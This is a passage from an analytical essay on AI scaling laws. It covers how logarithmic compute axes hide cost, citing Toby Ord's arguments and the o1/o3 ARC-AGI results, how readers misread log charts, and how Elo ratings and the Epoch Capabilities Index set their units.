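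Krajewski and colleagues fitted the constants on runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A more flexible formula, which allows a bend in the curve, had an average error of 2.5 points. In a separate comparison, the direct law had an error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. The team attributes the larger errors to mistakes in the first step carrying over into the second. These are good results, but 6.7 times is less than one order of magnitude, and the published comparisons don't include a plain logistic curve in log compute.

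The same experiments are also relevant to Altman's mention of resources used "to train and run" a model. On programming problems, where a model can make many attempts and only one has to pass, −ln of the pass rate also fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts. But the exponent grew with training compute, so extra attempts made more difference to the larger models. The two kinds of compute therefore can't be multiplied together into one quantity whose logarithm predicts the score.

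### How many benchmarks follow a simple law?

Earlier in 2025, Lourie, Hu and Cho had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* ("downstream" tasks are those other than predicting the next token). They reexamined the 46 tasks in an existing study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, showed no trend, scattered widely, or stayed flat and then shot up.

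They also found that trends depend on details of the experiment. For a reading task called CoQA, measuring loss on web text rather than computer code changed which of two training corpora looked better. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, performance improved steadily with model size in one study but not in another. The two studies differed in the number of answer options and in other ways.

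Lourie and colleagues disagree with Krajewski and colleagues partly because the two teams defined success differently. Lourie's team tested whether scores were linear in a transformed measure of loss, so they classed tasks whose scores follow a clean S-curve as "breakthrough" tasks, which are hard to extrapolate. Krajewski's team used a formula that describes exactly this kind of S-curve. The teams also tested different tasks, and Krajewski's twelve popular benchmarks are likely to be more predictable than Lourie's 46, which include the deliberately strange ones in BIG-Bench.

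Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe and one mixture of data for their main results. When they trained on plain web text instead, eight benchmarks still followed the formula, but the models did no better than chance on code and mathematics. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this literature, highlights a 2025 result in which loss predicted capability across changes in size, architecture and even tokeniser, provided the training data stayed the same. If so, a simple law relates compute to scores within one recipe, and changing the data gives a different law.

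Simple formulas can be far off when used to predict benchmark scores. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), Stanford researchers used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP. The large model scored 25.9%, but a standard scaling law predicted a score 13 points too low. Adding models of up to 10²² FLOP to the fit only reduced the error to 12 points. The small models scored so close to zero that their results showed almost no trend. The researchers then gave the models hints that made the questions easier, so that even the small ones got some right. A scaling law that accounts for the hints came within 3 points of the large model's score.

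A choice of scale needs this kind of test because the forecast covers three orders of magnitude. The standard law failed the test when applied to the original scores. The hints worked by changing how performance was measured rather than by changing the compute axis.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues more broadly that no simple family of formulas fits every task. On 66 tasks, logistic curves based on loss had an average error of 3.56%, compared with 1.99% for a neural network trained to continue the performance curves. The extra error seems acceptable for a readable formula with a few constants, but it suggests that the logistic curve is an approximation rather than a law.

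### Models from the same period

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closest to the comparison that the benchmark argument lacks. They gathered scores on six benchmarks for about 7,000 model versions, most of which had gone through post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. For each amount of training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, using a logistic curve in log compute with an adjustable top and bottom.

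This S-curve did as well as a more flexible one. The team fitted it to one period and checked it against models from the next few months. The share of new models below the curve differed from the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average, against 2.4 for the flexible curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. The check used only the range of compute that both periods covered, so it didn't test extrapolation. The curve hardly moved over time on four of the benchmarks, but it kept rising on hard mathematics problems. It also shifted on instruction-following, though less than on mathematics.

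Zhang and colleagues also modelled the log-odds of these top scores as a function of a model's size and release date. In the latest period, a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 1.75 to the log-odds on the hard mathematics benchmark and 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge (assuming their logarithms are natural). At those rates, raising the score from 10% to 90% takes 2.5 orders of magnitude in parameters for mathematics and about 4 for knowledge. Compute would have to grow by even more, unless the larger models trained on fewer tokens. The estimate from dates was a half to two orders of magnitude of effective compute, which at any one date should equal the same number of orders of magnitude of training compute. The ranges found here are wider than that estimate and not very similar to each other, although two benchmarks and a statistical model based on size rather than compute are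 limited evidence.

The attainable mathematics score of a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% over time. If a single multiplier on effective compute could represent this progress, the curve would shift left on a logarithmic axis and keep the same slope in log-odds. But the slope against model size tripled between the earliest and latest periods, from 0.25 to 0.76. The first slope is unreliable because the early scores were so close to zero. If the change is real, better methods helped large models more than small ones, and no single multiplier can represent the progress.

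The benchmarks tend to move together, which gives some support for a common scale. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues proposed "observational" scaling laws, which use the scores of existing models from many developers to infer a few underlying abilities, then relate those abilities to compute and to particular tasks. When Zhang and colleagues applied a similar analysis to their six benchmarks, three components accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores. Only the largest clearly rose with training compute, so a logarithmic compute scale could at best describe that one component.

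## What does a logarithmic compute axis hide about cost?

On a logarithmic axis, each tenfold increase in compute has the same width but costs about ten times as much as the one before. Toby Ord argued in two January 2025 essays for Forethought that this makes poor returns look like steady progress.

Ord contrasts the usual chart of Moore's law, where a straight line on a log y-axis makes growth look tamer than it is, with the charts that AI companies publish, where a straight line on a log x-axis makes diminishing returns look better than they are. Suppose a benchmark score rises by ten points with each tenfold increase in compute, and the current model cost $10 million to train. The next two ten-point gains look identical on a log x-axis, but the first costs another $90 million and the second costs another $900 million.

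### The twentieth power

*The Scaling Paradox*, the earlier of Ord's essays, starts from the power law that Kaplan and colleagues found, in which loss is inversely proportional to the 0.05th power of compute. Ord defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, so the compute needed rises as the 20th power of accuracy. A 10% gain in accuracy takes 6.7 times as much compute, and doubling accuracy takes about a million times as much. In computer science, a problem usually counts as tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, but Ord notes that those powers are rarely above 3, compared with 20 here.

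OpenAI's log-log charts made this hard to see. Ord points out that their axes were cropped so that each line ran from corner to corner, which makes any power law look equally steep. Readers have to check the numbers on the axes to see that compute grew a millionfold while the loss fell from 6 to 3.

But the 20th power is partly a result of how Ord measures accuracy. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the loss above the floor falls as the 0.178th power of compute, so halving it takes only about 49 times as much compute. The 70-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would lower the loss by 19% under Kaplan's formula, but under the Chinchilla formula it would cut the loss above the floor by more than half. Ord doubts that loss measures what people care about. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that the loss changed little from one GPT model to the next, although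 each model felt far better to use.

His point about cost doesn't depend on any of these measures. OpenAI had to pay for a 70-fold increase in compute, however much better we judge the new model to be.

### OpenAI's charts of o1 and o3

Ord's other essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, is mainly about inference compute, the compute a model uses while answering. In September 2024, OpenAI published two nearly straight lines for o1. They plot its accuracy on AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, against training compute and inference compute respectively.

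Neither compute axis had numbers, so readers could see that accuracy rose with compute, but not whether the full increase took 10 times as much compute or 10,000 times. Readers cannot work out cost from the slope of a line on such a chart.

We might also expect a straight line from brute force. Ord cites *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Brown and colleagues ran models up to thousands of times on the same problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On log-x charts, the share of problems solved looked fairly straight between about 20% and 80%. To see how this can happen, suppose a benchmark has four equal groups of questions, which a model answers correctly on one attempt in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 respectively.

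| Attempts per question | Questions solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

After the first ten attempts, each tenfold increase in attempts adds 23 to 25 points, even though the model gets no better at the questions. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but o1's charts couldn't show this.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 produced a more dramatic chart on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for most people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for a preview of o3 on 100 private puzzles, with costs that the organisation has since revised:

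| | Less compute | More compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Total cost | $2,680 | $456,000 |

The lower-compute configuration cost about $35 per solved puzzle. The higher-compute configuration solved about 12 more puzzles for another $453,000, or about $38,000 per additional puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* quotes an estimate that the higher-compute configuration wrote 43 million words per puzzle, about as many as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

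These costs are estimates, because OpenAI hadn't published a price for the preview. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* gives the initial estimate for the larger configuration as about $3,400 a puzzle. In spring 2025, ARC Prize switched to the prices of o1-pro, the most expensive model on the market, which raised the estimate to as much as $30,000. The current estimate of $4,560 uses the prices of the later o3-pro. The three estimates differ by less than a factor of ten, so the revisions would move the point only a short way along a logarithmic axis.

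Many people took the chart as proof that o3 was far better than o1. Ord objected that the two models had never been tested at the same cost. Even the cheaper version of o3 used more than ten times as much inference compute as the low-compute version of o1, and the expensive version used more than 1,000 times as much. OpenAI had also trained o3, but not o1, on some of the benchmark's public puzzles. ARC Prize called the result a genuine breakthrough, arguing that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to this score. That is a good argument that the new kind of model mattered, but it doesn't show that o3 was better than o1, which was also of the new kind. Ord thought that o3 was probably more efficient than o1, but that the public data gave only weak evidence of it.

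Log-x charts can still be useful for comparing methods over the same range of compute. If a new method reduces the compute needed for every result by the same factor, its curve shifts to the left. Ord would be more impressed by a curve that levels off higher or climbs more steeply. His example of a steeper climb is alpha-beta pruning, a way for a chess program to skip moves that can't affect its choice. In the best case, this halves the exponent in the compute needed to look ahead. If each position has ten possible moves, the program can then look eight moves ahead with the compute it previously needed to look four moves ahead.

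Ord also estimated when o3's result would become affordable. He assumed that each year better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 and the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.4, so costs fall about fourfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold fall takes five years.

The pace he assumed was far too slow. The Decoder reported that by spring 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 21% on the same benchmark for about five cents a puzzle, while o1-pro needed about $11 for a similar score. The two models were released within months of each other, yet their costs differed 220-fold. Part of that gap reflects o1-pro's unusually high price, and 21% is far below 87.5%. But the comparison shows how quickly the cost of a fixed score can fall when a developer releases a smaller, more efficient model.

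ARC Prize responded to o3 by requiring every reported result to include its cost. Its public leaderboard also leaves out systems that cost more than $10,000 to run, a rule that still appears on the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The rule makes the ranking fairer, but it removed o3's 87.5% score from the chart.

### Do people misread logarithmic charts?

Ord's complaint depends on readers overlooking the scale of an axis. Nobody seems to have tested this on charts of AI progress, but the COVID-19 pandemic prompted several experiments with charts of cases and deaths.

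In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,074 American adults a graph of total US COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020, with a randomly assigned linear or logarithmic vertical axis. They asked whether deaths had risen more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. In the linear group, 84% answered correctly. The published regression implies that 41% of the logarithmic group did, which is worse than guessing. A similar question about an invented disease produced a larger gap, with 92% correct in the linear group and 10% in the logarithmic group. Most people in the logarithmic group apparently chose the week in which the line rose more steeply. A steeper line on a logarithmic axis shows faster percentage growth, but can mean fewer additional deaths.

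The participants also predicted what the total number of deaths would be a week later. The team's summary, *People Do Not Understand Logarithmic Graphs Used to Visualize COVID-19*, gives average predictions of 71,250 in the logarithmic group and 63,429 in the linear group. The actual number was 54,256. Both groups were about equally confident, so the people who misread the graph had little idea that they had.

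Romano and colleagues also concluded that the choice of axis changed people's views on policy. For example, they estimated that the linear group wanted non-essential businesses to stay closed about 15 days longer. However, they adjusted that estimate for how well each person understood the graph, which the graph itself had affected. Without adjustments, the two groups differ by about two days, which could easily be chance. The evidence that people misread logarithmic graphs is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this changed their opinions.

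A Canadian experiment also found no effect on opinions. In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,500 people between 3 and 5 April 2020, showing one group a linear graph of cases, another a logarithmic one, and a third no graph. All three groups gave almost the same answers about whether they supported the instruction to stay at home and when they expected most people to return to work. Over half of participants gave the instruction the highest possible support, which left little room for a graph to raise it. The team also suggested that people had already seen many such graphs. They didn't test whether participants understood the graphs, so their result is compatible with the US comprehension results.

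Scientists make similar mistakes. In *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018) found that 22% of papers in the journal *Ecology* in 2015 had at least one logarithmic axis. They also surveyed nearly 1,000 members of the main American society of ecologists. According to *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, 93% interpreted linear graphs correctly, but only 56% interpreted log-log graphs correctly. This is the closest evidence to the AI case, because the log-log graphs had logarithmic horizontal axes and the readers were professionals.

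The evidence on whether logarithmic graphs help people predict growth is mixed. *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment* (Ryan and Evers, 2020) found that they led to worse predictions, and that education reduced the problem without removing it. But *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) found that people predicted exponential growth better from a logarithmic graph when the growth rate was about 31%. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), an experiment with hypothetical case numbers, found that linear graphs were better for describing the data and logarithmic ones for predicting growth. The results likely differ in part because the data had different shapes. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic graph, which people can extend with a ruler. Ryan and Evers used the American death toll in April 2020, which was already bending, so their participants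 had to judge how a curve would continue.

The same distinction may apply to charts with a logarithmic compute axis. They make it easy to read off the score that the next tenfold increase in compute would bring if the line continued, but hard to judge whether that increase is worth paying for.

### What one more order of magnitude costs

To see the cost of each step, suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, rents for $2 an hour, and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. The table applies these round numbers to 100-day training runs, starting with GPT-4's estimated compute.

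| Training compute | Chips | Rent | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5,800 | $28 million | 8 megawatts |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 58,000 | $280 million | 81 megawatts |
| 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 580,000 | $2.8 billion | 810 megawatts |
| 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 5.8 million | $28 billion | 8.1 gigawatts |

Each row is 27 centimetres to the right of the one above on the one-metre logarithmic ruler that runs from GPT-2 to GPT-4. A large company can finance the training run in the second row from its ordinary budget. The run in the last row would need about as much power as eight large nuclear reactors produce. These figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments. Better chips would lower every figure, but each run would still need ten times as much computing as the one before.

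Cost also depends on whether the compute is used for training or inference. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord imagined a model trained with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute that might cost a dollar an hour to run. He estimated that a system that reached the same ability through inference instead could cost $10,000 an hour. The two would get the same benchmark score, but only the cheaper one could compete with human workers in most jobs.

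### Room to scale and falling prices

Ord argues that scaling worked so well despite these poor returns because there was a lot of room to spend more. Academic computer scientists would have dismissed an experiment larger than any their departments had ever run. The people who pioneered scaling saw that a company could afford it, and that the results might be worth far more than the cost. But the room to spend more is finite. Training with a million times GPT-4's compute, on the chips in the table and over the same 100 days, would take about 8 terawatts, more than twice the world's average electricity generation.

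Falling prices also help developers keep scaling for longer. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as in Ord's figures, it grows tenfold in 1.7 years. In that time the price of compute falls by a factor of about 1.75, so the larger run costs 5.7 times as much as the smaller one rather than ten times. Better algorithms help too, by reducing the compute needed for a given result.

Ord replies that this only lowers the cost of each result by a constant factor, so an exponential cost remains exponential. That is true of many improvements, but not all. For example, the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with compute, so switching to it also improved the returns to scale.

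Diminishing returns to resources don't rule out a technology that transforms the economy, and Moore's law is an example. The cost of making something tends to fall as a power of the total number made so far, a pattern called Wright's law. On this view, chips became exponentially cheaper over time because the industry produced exponentially more of them. That progress would also flatten if plotted against total production on linear axes, yet chips still transformed the economy.

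The comparison is fair, but the exponents differ a lot. If each doubling of production cuts the unit cost by 20%, a typical figure for Wright's law, halving the cost takes about 8.6 times as much production. Halving a language model's loss on Kaplan's law takes a million times as much compute. Chipmakers also sold what they produced along the way, so sales largely paid for the growth in output, and AI developers need revenue from their models to pay for growth in compute.

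Sometimes a single success justifies an enormous cost. A proof of an important theorem or the design of a new drug needs to be found only once, and everyone can use it afterwards. Ord thought that showing superhuman AI to the United Nations General Assembly for six hours could be worth $6 million. ARC-AGI puzzles are different because their answers have no practical use.

This argument supports some very expensive runs, but cost still matters. Suppose each tenfold increase in spending raises the chance of solving a valuable problem by ten percentage points. Going from $1 million to $10 million costs an extra $9 million, which is justified if the solution is worth more than $90 million. The solution must be worth more than $900 million to justify the next tenfold increase, and more than $9 billion to justify the one after that. There is a limit to how much is worth spending even on a very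 valuable solution, although a sharp threshold in ability could make one step worth far more than the steps before and after it.

### Does value rise faster than measured capability?

The most important reply is that small gains in measured capability may be worth a lot of money. In the third of his "Three Observations", Altman called the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence "super-exponential", and he therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

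The mathematics behind this is simple. Suppose capability rises by a fixed amount with each order of magnitude of compute, and each unit of capability multiplies revenue by a fixed factor. The exponential then cancels the logarithm, and revenue is a power law in compute:

R = R₀·(C/C₀)^s

Here R₀ is the revenue at some starting amount of compute C₀, and s is 1 if ten times the compute brings in ten times the revenue. If s is below 1, each extra unit of compute brings in less revenue than the one before. If value is super-exponential in capability, s increases with scale, and returns to compute improve as a developer uses more of it.

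The formula also shows why we can't determine from Ord's 20th power alone whether scaling is profitable. If accuracy rises as the 0.05th power of compute and revenue rises as the 20th power of accuracy, revenue is proportional to compute. Ord conceded in *The Scaling Paradox* that financial returns might scale much better than technical measures do. He added that if returns rose faster than compute, this would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can.

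Altman gave no figures to support the third observation, and we can't test it as stated without a measure of intelligence. If someone defined intelligence as the logarithm of economic value, value would be exponential in intelligence by definition. We can avoid this problem by comparing revenue directly with compute. Both have units and a true zero, so s doesn't depend on the choice of capability scale.

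In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord proposed a test of this kind. If ten times as much compute brings in only five times as much revenue, s is 0.70, and investors may eventually stop paying. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion from a model that cost $100 million to train:

| Training cost | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 billion | $10 |
| $1 billion | $5 billion | $5 |
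| $10 billion | $25 billion | $2.50 |
| $100 billion | $125 billion | $1.25 |
| $1 trillion | $625 billion | $0.63 |

The early steps are very profitable even though s is below 1. The last step adds $900 billion in cost but only $500 billion in revenue. On a log-log chart, revenue and cost would be two straight lines with fairly similar slopes, and the point where they cross would be easy to miss.

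The table uses a constant price for compute. If companies scale slowly enough that the price falls by a factor of 1.75 between steps, ten times the compute costs only 5.7 times as much, and fivefold growth in revenue almost matches the increase. Ord's test is harder to pass when companies scale quickly, because prices have less time to fall.

The same test applies on a smaller scale to subscriptions. A plan that costs ten times as much as a company's basic one brings in more revenue than the basic plan only if more than a tenth of customers take it. Ord pointed out that if a fifth of customers did so at every such step, each plan would earn twice as much as the one below it.

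In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked Ord about an OpenAI post that, as the reader understood it, claimed value was growing exponentially along with costs. The reader considered estimating value from wages. If human work is paid by the hour, a model that can do tasks twice as long is worth twice as much per task, which wouldn't cover a cost that more than doubles. The reader thought this estimate was too simple and asked whether anyone had evidence of how value changes with capability. In the same thread, Ord said he expected rising inference costs to limit both what companies could serve and what customers could afford.

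Gregory Lewis suggests money as the least bad measure of AI progress. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, he argues that a customer's willingness to pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth, though not how much more capable the model is. A doubling of unemployment would obviously matter, whereas the importance of a new value on a capability index has to be explained. Lewis also expects that if AI transforms the world, economic statistics will reflect the change as it happens.

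He is cautious about all of these numbers. The revenue and capital spending of AI companies have grown roughly exponentially, but any effect on employment is hard to detect. Some of the revenue may come from AI companies buying from one another, or from prices set below cost. A model that is slightly better than its rivals may also win most of the market, in which case its lead in revenue would be much larger than its lead in capability.

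Falling prices distort revenue in the other direction. When the cost of an ARC-AGI puzzle at a given score falls from $11 to five cents, customers who buy 100 times as many answers spend less than half as much, even though they get far more use out of the models. If they buy 1,000 times as many, revenue rises by a factor of 4.5. Revenue therefore depends on competition and demand as well as on the models.

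Cost is a good measure for deciding whether the next tenfold increase in compute is worth buying, but it is a poor measure of how capable a model is.

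## What fixes the units of Elo ratings and capability indices?

The Elo rating measures gaps in skill between chess players, and its unit has a definite meaning. Epoch AI's capability index uses nearly the same formula, with benchmarks in place of opponents.

### Winning odds

Elo ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength. The odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths, so for strengths a and b,

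P(A beats B) = a/(a + b)

Suppose Ann's strength is 6, Ben's is 2 and Cat's is 1. Ann should win three games against Ben for each one she loses (75%), and Ben should win two against Cat for each loss (67%). Ann should then win six against Cat for each loss (86%). Someone who had seen only Ann play Ben and Ben play Cat could predict that last figure, then check it against games between Ann and Cat. The prediction would fail in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, because no set of strengths fits those results.

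Gregory Lewis points out in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that these strengths form a ratio scale. A player with zero strength always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent.

An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of this strength, plus a constant. If A and B now stand for the two ratings, the formula becomes

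P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means odds of 10^0.25, or 1.78 to 1, which is a 64% chance of winning. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or 91%. (In games with draws, a draw usually counts as half a win, and the formula gives the average score.)

The logarithm is convenient because a given lead in rating gives the same chance of winning at every level. A player who is 100 points ahead has a 64% chance whether the opponent is rated 200 or 3,000. On the strength scale, the 3,000-rated player would have ten million times the strength of the 200-rated one, and readers would have to divide large numbers to compare players. Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so the zero is arbitrary, and 400 just sets the size of a point.

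Game results can test the shape of the curve, so the shape is not arbitrary in this way. Chess ratings originally used the normal distribution. Lewis recounts that the logistic curve replaced it because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. If both curves give the stronger player 64% with a 100-point lead, the logistic curve predicts an upset in about one game in 100 with an 800-point lead, and the normal curve predicts one in about 480. There have been enough lopsided chess games to distinguish the two predictions.

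Even in chess, the unit measures winning rather than skill in a wider sense. Lewis gives the example of two job applicants, one 10% more productive than the other. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire the better one, while an employer who can only detect differences of 50% will choose almost at random. A rating based on jobs won would show a huge gap between the two applicants with the first employer and hardly any with the second. Similarly, the best chess programs practically never lose to a human, so their odds of winning are close to infinite, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess.

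### Questions as opponents

Item response theory treats a test question much like a chess opponent. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives a person or AI system of ability C the following chance of answering a question of difficulty D:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(D − C))

This is the Elo formula with different constants. The log-odds of a right answer are C − D, so each unit of ability multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, and is equivalent to 174 Elo points.

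Suppose one system has an ability of 2 and another has an ability of 1. They answer a question of difficulty 0 correctly 88% and 73% of the time, and a question of difficulty 2 correctly 50% and 27% of the time. In log-odds, the gap between them is exactly one unit on both questions, and it would be the same on any other. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on which questions they answer, a property that Rasch's followers call specific objectivity. If every system answers the same questions, the number of right answers contains all the information about ability that the model can use.

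Real questions differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones. The two-parameter model adds a slope α for each question, so the log-odds become α(C − D). If the harder question in the example has a slope of 2, the stronger system leads by one unit of log-odds on the easy question and by two on the hard one. A unit of ability no longer multiplies the odds by the same factor on every question. Lewis describes this as admitting that the questions measure ability in different units.

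The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the two-parameter formula for whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic curve, C is the AI model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, used each benchmark's average score because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions. A drawback of using averages is that splitting a benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty would make its questions count about twice as much, even with no new data.

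Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Ten ECI points multiply the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML but by about 8 on ARC-AGI, so their effect on the odds depends on the benchmark. In chess, a gain of 100 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor against any opponent.

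### Finding capability and difficulty together

At the start, nobody knows the capability of any AI model or the difficulty of any benchmark. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Although these definitions depend on each other, overlapping results are enough to solve for all the capabilities and difficulties at once.

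Suppose we give an easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Model P scores 88% on it, which is a log-odds of 2, so P's capability is 2. P scores 50% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2. Model Q scores 95% on the easy benchmark, which makes its capability 3, and 88% on the hard one. Q's capability is one unit above the hard benchmark's difficulty and its log-odds there is 2, so the hard benchmark's slope is 2. Model R was tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 73%, a log-odds of 1. With a slope of 2, R's capability is half a unit above the benchmark's difficulty, at 2.5, which is halfway between P and Q.

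Real scores are too noisy for an exact solution. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores. Their program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all to minimize the squared errors in the predicted scores, with a mild penalty on large values.

Two of these numbers can be chosen arbitrarily. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each difference C − D unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Multiplying the capabilities and difficulties by 10 and dividing the slopes by 10 doesn't change the predictions either. The team therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, to 0 and its slope to 1. With 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, that leaves 253 numbers to estimate.

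Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version of the fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each number. The public scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two scores have no margin of error. One ECI point is one-twentieth of the gap between them. That gap was 0.84 units on the original scale, so one original unit is about 24 points, and WinoGrande's zero would be near 87.

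### The curve that sets the spacing

As on other interval scales, like Celsius, the zero and the unit are free choices. They are the only free choices because the formula already specifies the link function, which is the curve that converts a gap between capability and difficulty into a score. A different link function gives different intervals.

The table compares three links, all equally steep at 50%. The clipped linear link is a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. Each entry is the capability gain, in logistic units, that a rise in score implies on a benchmark with a slope of 1.

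| Rise in score | Logistic | Normal curve | Clipped linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 73% to 88% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 88% to 95% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| 95% to 99% | 1.65 | 1.09 | 0.16 |

If a developer's models made these four gains in successive years, progress would be steady and then speed up with the logistic link, but slow down every year with the clipped linear one. The clipped linear link would also place R 61% of the way from P to Q instead of halfway.

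Ho and colleagues tried both links on their data using tenfold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data is used in turn to test a fit to the other nine tenths.

| | Logistic | Clipped linear |
|---|---|---|
| R² (higher is better) | 0.8641 | 0.8683 |
| Mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.0098 | 0.0095 |
| AIC (lower is better) | −6,490 | −6,472 |
| BIC (lower is better) | −5,178 | −5,159 |

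The clipped linear link does slightly better on R² and mean squared error. The logistic link does better on AIC and BIC, which penalise extra parameters, but both links have 253 parameters, so the penalties cancel out. The typical error is about 10 percentage points with either link. The team concluded that the two perform about equally well. Their data therefore can't show which set of intervals is right, and the logistic curve remains a convention.

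The choice of link matters more for extreme scores. Between 27% and 73%, the logistic and clipped linear links agree to within about 8%. Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, which excludes models with only extreme scores. Lewis considers the choice of link a fairly minor problem for the overall picture, though it can change the relative size of small gaps. He also replaced each model's ECI with its rank and found that the two have a correlation of about 0.97, so the charts look much the same.

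That correlation should not reassure us much, because rank is a poor measure of progress. If a developer released one excellent model in January, the top rank would rise by one, but if it released a hundred small upgrades on the way to the same model, the top rank would rise by a hundred. A chart of capability can therefore look sensible even when its vertical distances depend on something other than capability, such as the number of releases.

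### When benchmarks have different curves

A more serious assumption is that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from a shift and a stretch. Suppose instead that each benchmark b has its own increasing curve, score = f_b(C). We can then replace every capability C with any increasing function of it, such as e^C or C³, and adjust each curve so that every predicted score stays the same. The scores therefore determine only the order of the models. Psychometricians use Mokken scaling, a method of this kind, when they don't want to assume a particular curve.

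The shared curve lets a fit separate progress in models from changes in benchmarks. Lewis imagines a case where AI progress is slowing, and each new benchmark is only slightly harder than the last but covers a narrower range of ability. Scores on each new benchmark would still rise quickly, and someone looking only at the scores could mistake this for steady progress. The formula can correct for the narrower range through the slope, but only if the new benchmarks have the same curve as the old ones.

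There is no strong reason to expect this of tests as different as chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks. But random differences in shape would partly cancel out over dozens of benchmarks. The whole trend would bend only if the curves changed shape systematically as benchmarks got harder. That could happen, since newer and harder benchmarks also tend to test different skills, but the possibility alone doesn't show that the ECI trend is wrong.

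Educational researchers who follow children over several years link together tests of increasing difficulty, much as Epoch AI does with benchmarks. Lewis reports that, depending on the method, the resulting scale can make the children seem to advance rapidly or level off, and there is little evidence to decide between the two. Epoch AI's index could have the same problem. Educational researchers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of children, whereas Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the index at 41 benchmarks, and most models have been tested on only a minority of them.

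### Can a test produce true intervals?

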